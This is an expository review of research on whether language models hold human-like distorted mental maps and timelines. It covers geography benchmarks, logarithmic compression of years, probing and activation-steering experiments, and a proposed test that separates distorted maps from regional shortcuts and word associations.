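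All these scores are for models with little or no room to reason. Truong and colleagues set the GPT-5 models to low reasoning effort, switched reasoning off for most of the other models that had it, and did not tell the models to think step by step. The prompt allowed models to show calculations, and some did. Even so, the scores are weak evidence of what the same models could do if they first wrote out the coordinates they remembered and then compared them.

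### Repeating the distortion test on newer models

*GPSBench* also contains what seems to be the only published repetition of the Heidelberg group's distortion questions as of December 2026. Truong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without built-in reasoning, the companion study's 22 questions, first unchanged and then with each city's coordinates added.

| Type of question | Questions | Correct without coordinates | Correct with coordinates |
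|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Alignment | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Distance within and between states | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each group includes controls, so seven out of ten on the hierarchical questions could mean that GPT-4.1 missed three of the five misleading ones. The alignment score is what we would get if it still failed on Rome and Monaco. With coordinates, it got every question in these two groups right, which means it compared latitudes rather than using the initial direction of the shortest route. This makes it a little less likely that earlier models answered "northwest" because they were using the shortest route on a globe.

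The zeros in the last two rows seem more likely to come from a scoring fault than from the deeper limits in spatial reasoning to which Truong and colleagues attribute them. These groups include the easy controls that GPT-4 had answered correctly ten times out of ten, and GPT-4.1 scored 99.1% on calculating distances from coordinates. The rotation questions only require comparing two longitudes. Elsewhere in the benchmark, Mistral's smaller model scored 0.6% on a question with four options, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which also suggests that the scoring sometimes rejects answers for their format.

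No published study appears to have tried the distortion questions on a reasoning model or in a language other than English. Cohn and Blackwell listed a test of this kind on real places as future work in 2025. Older scores can't be assumed to hold for newer models, because the best accuracy on Cohn and Blackwell's imaginary walks rose from 60% to 92% in about a year, with the reasoning model o1 in first place. In *QSTRBench* (2026), GPT-5.2, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered all 99 questions about compass relations between abstract points correctly. If such models still put Toronto north of Portland, the error is unlikely to come from confusion about what "north" means.

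Reasoning may help less when the model has to remember where things are. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions about real places, many of them obscure, in 201 countries and territories. Reasoning before answering raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered one Qwen model's by 1.8. When the researchers supplied the relevant facts and let the models run code, average accuracy on direction questions was 89%. Reasoning could make more difference for famous cities, whose coordinates GPT-4 could recite.

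*MultiGlobeQA* also asked its questions in 17 languages. Without outside help, each model's accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points between its best and worst languages. This is only weak evidence that the models use the same knowledge in every language, because three of the four scored below 5% in English, which left little room for differences. The questions also did not test cases where a place's region suggests a different answer from its true position.

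The other recent tests have the same gap. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) is multilingual but uses household scenes. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses real British electoral wards and finds that most models call many pairs "far" that are close by the researchers' cutoff. This may only mean that the models apply a stricter standard of closeness.

Any new test also has to control how the model reaches its answer. Janowicz and colleagues point out that systems from 2025 onwards often pass geometrical problems to a program, which can hide errors in the model. A chatbot that looks up two latitudes and subtracts them will put Toronto south of Portland whatever the model itself has learned. Researchers would therefore have to ask the same questions with tools switched off, once for an immediate answer and once with time to reason.

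## Distortions in judgements of years and dates

A wrong date can only be too early or too late, so dates are simpler to test than places. Psychologists have found that people's errors about time depend on their vantage point and on how they divide the past into periods, much as their errors about places depend on vantage point and borders.

### Why nearby differences seem larger

Holyoak and Mah (1982) asked students to imagine standing on the Pacific or Atlantic coast of the United States and then to judge distances between cities across the country. Students who imagined the Pacific coast judged western cities to be farther apart than students who imagined the Atlantic coast did, and the pattern reversed for eastern cities.

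Holyoak (1978), in *Comparative Judgments with Numerical Reference Points*, had already found a similar effect with numbers. People saw two digits and chose the one closer to a reference digit, and their reaction times depended on the ratio of the digits' distances from the reference. If the reference is 1, the digits 2 and 4 are at distances of 1 and 3, a ratio of 3. The digits 7 and 9 are at distances of 6 and 8, a ratio of 1.33, so that choice should be harder even though the digits in each pair differ by 2.

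The Weber-Fechner law, which comes from nineteenth-century research on the senses, also depends on ratios:

S = k × log(I ÷ I₀)

S is the strength of a sensation, I is the intensity of whatever causes it, I₀ is the weakest intensity a person can detect, and k is a constant. The step from 1 kilogram to 1.1 should therefore feel as large as the step from 10 kilograms to 11.

To apply the law to time, let I be the number of years before the present, with k set to 1. In 2025, the years 2020 and 2015 are 5 and 10 years back, so the distance between them is ln(10/5), or 0.69. The years 1530 and 1525 are 495 and 500 years back, so the distance between them is ln(500/495), or 0.01. The law makes the recent five-year gap about 69 times as large as the older one.

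People make larger errors when dating older events. In *Telescoping is not time compression* (Rubin and Baddeley, 1989), psychologists dated research talks from the previous two years, and their errors grew by 0.4 days for each day that had passed since the talk. This growth could come from a logarithmic mental timeline with errors of constant size, or from an evenly spaced one if memories become vaguer at a steady rate. Rubin and Baddeley assume that memories become vaguer in this way to explain why people often report old events as recent. People mistakenly date some earlier events to the period they are asked about, and there are no future events that they could misdate to the same period to balance these errors.

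Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan make a similar point about space. People in their experiments who had to remember the position of a dot in a circle divided the circle into quadrants and misplaced the dot towards the middle of its quadrant. The researchers suggest that their model could also explain the bias that Weber's law describes, without assuming that memory uses a distorted scale. A logarithmic pattern in someone's answers is therefore weak evidence that their memory uses a logarithmic scale.

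### Boundaries, rounding and association

Huttenlocher, Hedges and Prohaska (1988) applied this kind of explanation to dates. Suppose a student saw a film on the fifth day of term and remembers the date with an error of up to ten days either way, every error being equally likely. She could remember any date from five days before term to the fifteenth day. If she knows that she saw the film during term, she will reject the earlier dates, and her average answer will be day 7.5. The boundary moves her average estimate 2.5 days further into term, even though her memory is unbiased.

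Rounding can also create a bias. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Bradburn (1990) found that people asked how long ago something happened prefer round answers such as 14, 21, 30 and 60 days. If everyone chose the nearest of these, they would round 26 to 29 days up to 30, and 31 to 44 days down to 30. More events would therefore be reported as too recent than as too old.

Kurbat, Shevell and Rips (1998) tested the effect of term boundaries using events with known dates. Students at the University of Chicago looked through a list of 235 campus events from the previous year, such as films and basketball games, and dated the ones they had attended. The researchers found little sign that students moved events towards the start or end of term, as they might have done because those dates are easy to remember. Students tended to give events early in a term dates that were too late, which better fits a drift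 towards the middle. But there were so few summer events that it was hard to tell exactly where the errors changed direction. In a separate test of whether dates moved towards any boundary, the students' dates were on average 20.2 days from the nearest one, about the same as the 19.5 days for the true dates.

The bias over the whole year was clearer. Students dated events from winter and spring too late and events from autumn too early, probably because they guessed a date near the middle of the year when they were unsure. *The Development of Temporal Memory for Complex Events* reports a similar bias in six-year-olds, who placed the early events of a film too late. Ten-year-olds and adults did so less.

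*Association as a Cause of Dating Bias* (Kemp, 1996) offers another explanation for why recent events seem too old and old events too recent. People who do not know when something happened may date it by related events whose dates they know better. Two experiments supported predictions from this idea. The Alberta students seem to have worked out the latitude of Athens in a similar way, from the warmth of Greece. William Friedman's review *Time in Autobiographical Memory* (2004) concludes that people mostly reconstruct when things happened, and finds no support for a memory store arranged by time or for a uniform system of date labels. If people can date events without an internal timeline, human-like dating errors in a language model cannot show that the model has one.

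### A million pairs of years

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, looked for logarithmic compression in 12 language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, four Llama 3 models and six Qwen2.5 models. They asked each model to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gave a million ratings per model. As a control, they repeated the task with the word "number" in place of "year". They subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance and tested how well three formulas predicted it.

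The first formula treats the years i and j as ordinary numbers on a logarithmic scale:

d_log = |log i − log j|

The second, the Levenshtein distance, counts how many digits have to be changed, added or removed to turn one year into the other. It is 1 for 1625 and 1925 but 4 for 1999 and 2000. The third measures time from a reference year R, which the researchers set at 2025:

d_ref = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||

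This version applies when both years are on the same side of R. If one is earlier than R and the other later, the formula adds the two logarithms instead of subtracting them.

The table gives the R² of each formula. It leaves out the two smallest Llama models, for which every formula had an R² of zero on years.

| Model | Years: log | Years: digits | Years: reference | Numbers: log | Numbers: digits | Numbers: reference |
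|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
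| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that larger models adopt a reference point near the present and compress time on both sides of it, as the Weber-Fechner law would predict. The change of wording clearly affects which formula fits best. For plain numbers, it is the simple logarithm in nearly every model that gives a usable result, while for years it is the reference formula in six of the 12 models.

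But the reference formula often fit years better than the simple logarithm did because the logarithm's fit worsened from numbers to years. GPT-4o's fit to the reference formula also fell, from 0.65 for numbers to 0.54 for years. In seven of the ten models in the table, the formula built around 2025 fits plain numbers better than it fits years, although 2025 is not the present year when it is just a number.

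### What the reference formula measures

The way the formula handles years on opposite sides of 2025 may explain this. For 1600 and 1900, which are 425 and 125 years before 2025, it subtracts the logarithms of those numbers and gives a distance of 1.2. For 1900 and 2150, which are each 125 years from 2025, it adds the logarithms and gives 9.7. The second pair is closer together in time, but the formula puts it about eight times as far apart.

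Across all pairs, whether the two years are on the same side of 2025 alone accounts for about 94% of the variance in the formula's distances. The latitudes of cities have the same problem, because country labels alone account for almost all the variance.

The digits contain most of that information. Every year after 2025 in the test begins with a 2, and 475 of the 500 years before it begin with a 1. A program that only checked whether two years had the same first digit would fit the reference formula with an R² of about 0.85, higher than that of any of the models, without having a timeline or a logarithmic scale. The models must be doing something more complicated, since their fits are much lower, but a good fit to this formula is poor evidence of compressed time.

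The choice of 2025 as the reference year is another weakness. The AAAI conference version explains that letting the reference year vary generally gave results the researchers could not interpret, because a year's meaning in a model mixes temporal, numerical and other properties. Without fits for other reference years, we cannot tell whether 2025 fits better than another year, such as 2000.

Li, Yao and colleagues also estimated the reference year without the formula. They moved a five-year window along the calendar and looked for where a model rated neighbouring years as least alike. The estimate was fairly clear for five models: 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini, 2012 for Qwen2.5 14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. This is better evidence that these models distinguish recent years more finely. But the most has been written about recent years, so a model could do this by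 having more information about each year, without measuring time from a "now".

Asking how similar two years are is ambiguous. Someone with a perfect memory for dates might call 1914 and 1939 very similar because a world war began in each. The models rated pairs of future years as more alike than pairs of past years, which is a reasonable judgement and not a mistake about time, since so little distinguishes 2310 from 2340.

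### Inside the models

To find out where the pattern came from, Li, Yao and colleagues gave the ten open models the same digits after "Year:" and after "Number:" and looked for neurons that responded much more strongly after "Year:". Typically, 0.67% to 1.71% of neurons did, mostly in the middle and late layers. In several models, the average output of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest at a particular year and rose for earlier and later years. The researchers compared this output with log|2025 − year|, treating past and future years separately. In the best layer of Qwen2.5 72B, the R² for past years was 0.756.

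The researchers fitted past and future years separately, so the change from past to future at 2025 cannot produce this result. However, they fitted only a logarithm, so the result does not show that a logarithm describes the neurons better than another curve would. The neurons might also track how familiar a year is, since recent years are probably the most common in the training text.

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the three distances from activations recorded while the models compared years. In the Qwen models, the simple logarithm became decodable in the early layers. The reference distance became decodable in later layers, where the simple logarithm became less so. In the larger Llama models, both were about equally decodable by the final layers. Li, Yao and colleagues describe this as a progression from numerical value to a sense of time. But a probe for the reference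 distance can succeed mostly by detecting whether the two years are on the same side of 2025. In the last layers, it may also be detecting the similarity rating the model is about to give.

### The same pattern in text embeddings

The most important finding for the idea of an internal timeline comes from three embedding models, which turn text into vectors and make no judgements about years. Li, Yao and colleagues compared the vectors for every pair of years and found dense clusters in the distant past and future. The reference formula predicted the distances between vectors with an R² of 0.64 for Qwen's embedding model, 0.57 for OpenAI's and 0.52 for Google's. These fits are as good as those for the chat models' ratings, though the digit formula fit Google's model slightly better, with an R² of 0.54.

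The researchers attribute this to the training text. Few documents describe distinct events in 2310 or 2340, so those years get similar vectors. In their view, a language model builds its own sense of time from the structure of that text. But if vectors that only reflect how people write about years already show the compression, then we can't tell from compression in a model's answers whether the model has a timeline or only word associations.

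The embedding models are an imperfect measure of what is in the text because they are large neural networks themselves, and Google's and Qwen's were built from language models. Static embeddings like the ones Barenholtz used would be a better control. If they showed the same compression, explaining it would not require a timeline; otherwise, the difference would have to come from the language models' own processing.

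### Asking for dates instead

Questions about actual dates would have correct answers, and researchers could choose them so that a model using a timeline would make different mistakes from one using a set of period labels. Mozart died in 1791, Haydn in 1809 and Beethoven in 1827. Both gaps are 18 years, but only the first crosses into a new century. If century boundaries affect a model as state borders affect people, it should tend to judge Mozart's and Haydn's deaths as farther apart than Haydn's and Beethoven's. The weak ordering within centuries in Llama-2's activations makes this error plausible.

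These composers are too famous for a real test, since a model can recall their dates and subtract. A database of lesser-known people would supply many similar groups of three and would also allow a test of single dates. If a model guesses near the middle of a century when it is unsure, it should date deaths in 1795 too early and deaths in 1805 too late. An evenly spaced timeline with random errors would not shift the two groups in opposite directions.

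## Telling a distorted map from associations and copied human errors

Suppose a language model answers that Reno is northeast of San Diego, a mistake most people also make. At least four kinds of system would give this answer, so it isn't enough to show that the model has a mental map with the same fault as people's.

The model may have a distorted map that places Reno too far east or San Diego too far west, and work out the direction correctly from these wrong positions. Or it may store the right positions but, instead of comparing longitudes, infer the answer from the fact that Nevada is generally east of California.

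A model could also store no city positions. Writers often mention San Diego with *beach* and *Pacific*, and Reno with *desert* and *Nevada*. If *Pacific* often appears with *west* in the training text, the model will answer that San Diego is farther west, even though it has no record of where either city is.

Finally, the model may repeat a mistake people have made in writing. Fulman and colleagues suggest that human bias could enter a model through false statements in its training text, through simplified descriptions, or through associations that conflict with geography. Only repeating the false statements is copying in the strict sense. A writer who says that Nevada lies east of California is correct, so a model that applies this to Reno is taking the shortcut rather than copying a mistake.

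All four explanations predict the wrong answer about Reno, but they differ on other questions:

| | Distorted map | Correct positions, biased shortcut | Associations without positions | Copied human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position given for each city separately | Wrong in a way that matches the answer | About right | Typical of the region | May not match the answer |
| Other questions about the same city | Matching errors in distance and direction | Errors where regions mislead | Errors where vocabulary misleads | Errors where people often make them in writing |
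| Obscure towns near the same border | Errors if the map is distorted there | Errors like those for famous cities | Errors if the towns share their state's vocabulary | Few consistent errors |
| Time to reason before answering | Little help | Much help | Little help | Helps if the model also knows the positions |
| Invented towns in invented regions | No consistent error | Errors towards the regions' positions | No consistent error | No consistent error |

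GPT-4's answer about Portland and Toronto contradicted the correct coordinates it had printed. This fits a shortcut or a copied error better than a distorted map, but it does not rule out the map. A model can memorise a famous city's coordinates as a string of digits and answer questions about direction from something else, which could be a distorted map.

One model may also use several methods. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small networks on random walks through grids. The resulting model used a simple heuristic after seeing only a short stretch of a walk and map-based inference after seeing a longer one. A language model could similarly use a map for some pairs of cities and the states for others.

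### Linguistic latitude

Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, asked whether word associations could account for distortions in people's own judgements. They used fastText word vectors and calculated a position for each city from its similarity to the words for the compass directions:

linguistic latitude = cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

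linguistic longitude = cos(city, East) − cos(city, West)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two word vectors. The cosine is larger for words that occur in similar contexts. If a city's vector had a cosine of 0.30 with "North" and 0.22 with "South", its linguistic latitude would be 0.08. Like Louwerse and Zwaan's method, this method isn't trained on true coordinates. But it fixes which way is north, whereas their newspaper maps could come out upside down or mirrored.

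For 25 European capitals in eight languages, these values rose with the true coordinates, but the fit was poor, with a pseudo-R² (a version of R² for this type of model) of 0.24 for latitude and 0.10 for longitude. Gatti and colleagues then tested whether the word-based positions could predict how people judge cities.

The researchers showed 43 Italian students the names of two Italian cities and asked them to press a key for the more northern one as quickly as possible. The 11 cities ranged from Milan to Palermo. For each pair, the researchers calculated the differences in true latitude and in linguistic latitude, and tested how well each predicted the students' accuracy and response times. In another experiment, 41 students saw a red dot on a blank map of Italy and chose which of two cities it marked. The predictors for this experiment also included longitude.

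The researchers compared predictors by the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

L is the probability of the data under the fitted model, and k is the number of parameters it adjusts. A lower score is better. The geographic and linguistic models have equal numbers of parameters, so a difference of Δ between their scores means that the data are e^(Δ/2) times as probable under the model with the lower score.

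| Task | Measure | Better predictor | AIC difference (at least) | Times as probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is farther north? | Accuracy | Geography | 11 | 245 |
| Which city is farther north? | Response time | Language | 17 | 4,900 |
| Which city is at the dot? | Accuracy | Geography | 6 | 20 |
| Which city is at the dot? | Response time | Language | 2.2 | 3 |

Geography better predicted whether students answered correctly, while language better predicted how quickly they gave correct answers. Gatti and colleagues conclude that people use both spatial knowledge and linguistic experience. They treat an AIC difference above 2 as significant, but a difference of 2 is weak evidence, a ratio of about three to one, so support for the response-time result comes mostly from the task without a map.

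The study also tested less than its talk of distortions suggests, because both predictors were absolute differences. Suppose the word vectors put Bologna far south of Florence, when it is actually north. The linguistic predictor would count this as an easy pair, although anyone who relied on those associations should get it wrong. The results show that people answer faster when language separates two cities clearly, but not that they err in the direction language suggests. The two predictors were also so closely correlated that the researchers had to fit them in separate models, so it's unclear how much each contributes on its own.

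### Why shared errors need not mean shared maps

Even so, the result adds to Friedman and Brown's reasons for doubting that human-like errors indicate a map. If some of the pattern in human errors follows word associations, a language model could reproduce that part from associations alone.

Suppose that, across many pairs of cities, people's errors and a model's errors each correlate at 0.6 with the errors of word vectors. Even if people and the model have nothing else in common, their errors will correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A researcher who measured only that correlation might take it as evidence that people and the model have similar maps.

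The influence could also run from mental maps to text. People with distorted maps wrote the text, so word vectors may predict human response times because the vectors reflect those maps. A language model could then reproduce the effects of a human map without having a map of its own.

Researchers can still trace errors to their source when they control what people learned from. *Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language Statistics* (Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse, 2013) describes an experiment by Louwerse and Benesh in which participants drew the locations of cities in Middle-earth, the setting of Tolkien's novels. Some had read the novels, and others had only studied a map. The readers' drawings agreed more closely with how often the city names appear together in the text, while the other group's drawings agreed more closely with the map.

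The information people use to judge distance can also depend on the task. Tillman and colleagues asked 93 students in Memphis whether pairs of American cities were close together, showing one name above or beside the other. The true distance between the cities predicted response times in every arrangement. How often the names appeared together in text predicted response times only when the arrangement contradicted the map, such as when Miami was shown above Memphis. This effect was barely significant for east-west pairs. A language model might likewise make human-like errors in one format but not another, so a single kind of question would be a poor test.

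### Pattern matching in people and models

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found common errors on questions that need no knowledge of geography. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes to complete. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, and the same would be true of a painting that started north of Ali. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 64% of the time about distant things such as cities and 58% of the time about nearby things such as paintings. The models also tended to do better with distant things.

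The scenes covered 11 categories, including spilled water and soup on a stove, each in two formats. Across these 22 combinations, the scores of Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. People who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong when they saw it again, so the human errors were not just lapses of attention.

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the source of the resemblance in the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Some heads affected the answer mainly when the content of a scene changed, such as from a painting to a mountain, and others mainly when the relation changed, such as from north to south. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the model's resemblance to people much more than switching off the relation-sensitive ones, which had even less effect than switching off randomly chosen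 heads.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models respond like people because they match patterns, but state that this does not rule out world models. The experiment is better evidence than a correlation because it changed the model's internal processing. However, switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more. A model that can no longer distinguish a stove from a table will resemble people less for that reason alone, so general damage may explain part of the effect.

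The strongest models made fewer of the human errors. People averaged 71% accuracy, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, and these two models resembled people less than some weaker models did. If the same holds for geography, human-like distortions will become rarer as models improve, whether or not the models have maps.

### What a probe can predict about Reno

A probe may be a direct test for a distorted map if its errors are small compared with the distance between the cities being tested. If such a probe wrongly places Reno east of San Diego, the model may represent it there too.

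San Diego is at 32.72 degrees north and 117.16 west, and Reno is at 39.53 north and 119.81 west. A degree of latitude is about 111.2 kilometres, and halfway between the two cities a degree of longitude is about 89.9. So Reno is 6.81 × 111.2 ≈ 757 kilometres north and 2.65 × 89.9 ≈ 238 kilometres west of San Diego, and the direction is

arctan(238 ÷ 757) ≈ 17 degrees west of north

The relative position of the states gives a very different direction. Nevada's geographic centre is about 239 kilometres north and 248 kilometres east of California's, which is 46 degrees east of north, or almost exactly northeast. Answering from the positions of the states therefore leads to the same mistake that people make.

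The median error that Barenholtz measured for Llama-2-7B, 758 kilometres, is more than three times the east-west distance between the two cities. For a rough estimate of what this means, suppose that the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and that the errors for different cities are independent. The standard deviation along each axis is then 758 ÷ 1.18, or about 644 kilometres. For the difference between two cities it is 644 × √2 ≈ 910 kilometres. The chances that the probe gets each part of the direction right are

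P(Reno west of San Diego) = Φ(238 ÷ 910) ≈ 0.60

P(Reno north of San Diego) = Φ(757 ÷ 910) ≈ 0.80

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean.

The errors may not be independent. If the probe moves the whole west coast by the same amount, the mistakes cancel when we compare two cities on it. The probe's ordering of places within countries allows for this. For two quantities that follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the chance of putting a random pair in the right order is

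P = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

Within countries, Llama-2's r for longitude was 0.24 on the same places, which gives 58%. A probe trained after Barenholtz removed the country information had an r of 0.53, which gives 68%. These figures are for an average pair of places in one country, and the probe may do better or worse in the western United States.

A decoded map with Reno on the wrong side of San Diego is therefore very weak evidence of a distortion, since by the first estimate inaccuracy alone would produce it 40% of the time. A map with Reno on the correct side is no stronger evidence against one. Such a probe can place Reno north of San Diego with some confidence, but nobody doubts that the model has this information.

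Many pairs together can be informative even if no single pair is. With about 200 independent pairs, a test at the usual 5% significance level would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a predictor that is right 60% of the time from a coin toss.

### A proposed test

A better test could combine matched pairs of real towns, invented towns, and a statistical comparison of the four explanations. Nobody seems to have run such a test in this form.

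The matched pairs could work like Toronto and Rochester, but with adjoining towns, such as South Lake Tahoe, California, and Stateline, Nevada. Both are about 2.8 degrees of longitude west of San Diego. If the model puts Stateline east of San Diego much more often than it does South Lake Tahoe, the difference is probably due to the state.

This comparison would show whether regions bias the answers, but not how. The model's map might place all of Nevada too far east, or the model might have answered from the states or the vocabulary associated with them. Invented towns help because the model can't have copied an error about a town nobody has written about.

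In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) told models how people in a family were related, or who was older than whom, and asked about relations they had not stated. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could answer, even when the names were random three-letter strings. But they mostly stored the relations as separate links and combined them when asked, rather than placing everything in one coordinate system. Correct answers about invented towns would therefore not prove that a model had put them on a map.

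How the model learns the locations also matters. If the prompt gives coordinates for both towns, the model only has to subtract them, which recent models do well. Researchers could instead teach the locations by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), GPT-3.5 models learned only the distances and directions from places with names such as "City 50337" to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The models could then often say which country the place was in and what people eat there. But City 50337 was Paris, so a model could have connected the number to everything it already knew about Paris. To avoid this, invented towns should be in places where there is no well-known city.

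A failure to learn new towns would be hard to interpret, because a model that has a map may still fail to put them on it, depending on how it learned about them. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, then added 100 cities on an imaginary Atlantis in the Atlantic. Networks that learned the new cities through distances could use them only in questions about distance, while those that learned them through angles improved on all the tasks. The proposed test should therefore teach locations in more than one way, including through directions.

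Researchers could also teach two copies of a model that an invented town is in different states, which they couldn't do with a real town without contradicting the facts. They could place the town right on the border between Nevada and California and teach both copies the same facts about its location, except that one learns it is in Nevada and the other that it is in California. Any consistent difference in where the copies place the town relative to San Diego must come from the state's name. The researchers could then repeat this with invented states that have no words associated with them. An error in the direction of the invented states would be evidence for the shortcut over word associations.

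For real towns, the researchers could compare the explanations with a regression, which estimates how much each of several quantities contributes to an outcome. They would ask the model how many kilometres one town is east of the other, counting west as negative, and fit

A = b₀ + b_T·T + b_R·R + b_D·D + b_S·S + b_H·H + error

A is the model's answer and T is the true separation. R is the separation between the regions' centres, D is the separation decoded from the model's activations, S is the separation predicted from static vectors, and H is the average human answer. For San Diego and Reno, T is −238 and R is +248. Because the equation includes T, the other terms can improve the fit only by accounting for the model's errors. Researchers should fit the coefficients, b, on one set of towns and test the predictions on another.

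The probe for D should predict each town's position, and the researchers should then subtract one position from the other. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, a nonlinear probe almost perfectly recovered the distances that a linear probe had missed, so a low score can come from using the wrong kind of probe.

A large b_D would favour a distorted map, particularly if a town that the probe places too far east is also too far east in the model's answers comparing it with many other towns. A large b_R with accurate decoded positions would favour the shortcut, and more so if the bias disappears when the model can reason before answering. If b_S is large and the decoded positions don't help explain the errors, word associations are the better explanation. If the model copied human errors, H should explain errors that the other quantities cannot, but only for well-known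 pairs, and the bias should be absent for invented towns.

Several results would remain ambiguous. Human answers and static vectors may be too closely correlated to separate, as geography and language were in the Italian experiments. Decoded positions overlap with regions because much of what a probe detects is country membership. A model that answered every question correctly would make no errors to analyse.

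Noise in the probe creates another problem. When a predictor contains random error, its coefficient shrinks, in the simplest case by the factor

variance of the signal ÷ (variance of the signal + variance of the noise)

If the standard deviation is 500 kilometres for the separations on the model's map and 910 kilometres for the probe's noise, this factor is 0.23. A model that answered entirely from its map would then appear to rely on it only slightly, and the regression could attribute the rest to regions or static vectors. More accurate probes would help, as would larger models whose positions can be decoded more precisely.

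The probe can also hide the distortion it is meant to find, because it learns to predict true coordinates. Suppose a model's map places all of Nevada 300 kilometres too far east, and its activations also record which towns are in Nevada. The probe can learn to move those towns 300 kilometres back west, and the decoded map will look correct, so a small b_D would not rule out a distorted map. Training the probe without Nevada would prevent this correction, but probes do worse in regions they were not trained on.

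Even a large b_D would show only that the decoded positions and the answers vary together, possibly because word associations influence both. Testing whether the positions cause the answers requires changing the model's activations. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), such changes shifted a model's spatial answers, but the features involved were mostly specific to one type of task.

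## Does the model use what the probe reads?

To find out whether a model uses the latitude that a probe reads, researchers change the activation so that the probe reads a different latitude, then check whether the model's answers change to match.

### Moving an activation

The invented two-number activations from the first section can illustrate the procedure. Oslo's activation was (5, 1), and the probe calculated latitude as 10 × first number + 5 × second number + 5, which gives 60 degrees.

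Researchers first need a direction to move in. The probe's weights, here (10, 5), supply one, because the latitude reading rises fastest when the activation moves that way. Another common choice is the difference between the average activations of northern and southern cities. They then move the activation along the direction:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

The number α sets the size of the move. To lower the reading by 10 degrees, α has to be −10 ÷ (10² + 5²) = −0.08. Oslo's activation becomes (4.2, 0.6), and the probe now reads 50 degrees. The later layers run as usual from the changed activation, and the researchers ask the model whether Oslo is north of Copenhagen, which is at about 56 degrees. If the model uses the latitude the probe reads, its answer should switch from yes to no.

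The answer might also switch because the change damaged the activation, so researchers repeat the test with a change of equal size in a random direction. For example, they could move Oslo to (5.4, 0.2), where the probe still reads 60 degrees. If this move changes the answer just as often, the first result is not evidence that the model uses latitude.

However, a random direction is a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it will usually be almost at right angles to any direction the model uses, so it may have little effect. A direction that separates cities by another property, such as population, would be a stronger control.

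This kind of experiment became well known through Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained it only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes could read the state of every square from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations until the probe read a different board, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal on the new board.

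In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes also worked when they predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. Moving activations along these linear directions also changed the predicted moves. Othello is a favourable case because its rules determine exactly which moves should become legal when one disc changes colour. Most questions about a city have no such rule, and a city's location is strongly correlated with its country, language and climate.

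### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Chen and colleagues tried this with cities from 100 countries. Their models were GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, and DeBERTa-v2, with 1.5 billion. They changed each activation in many small steps:

h ← h − ∂L/∂h

Here h is the activation and L is the error in the probe's estimate of the city's location. Each step moves h in the direction that reduces L fastest, and reversing the sign of the step increases L.

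For the first test, the researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, then edited the activations in earlier layers. The classifier became more accurate when the edits moved the probe's reading towards the city's true location and less accurate when they moved it away. Random changes had no effect. When they moved Tokyo's reading towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

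Because a trained classifier's output is not the model's own answer, Chen and colleagues also had GPT-Neo complete a sentence saying which country a city is in. Accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points after 80 steps towards the true location and fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from it. They suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so better location information could hardly help, while removing that information sharply reduced accuracy.

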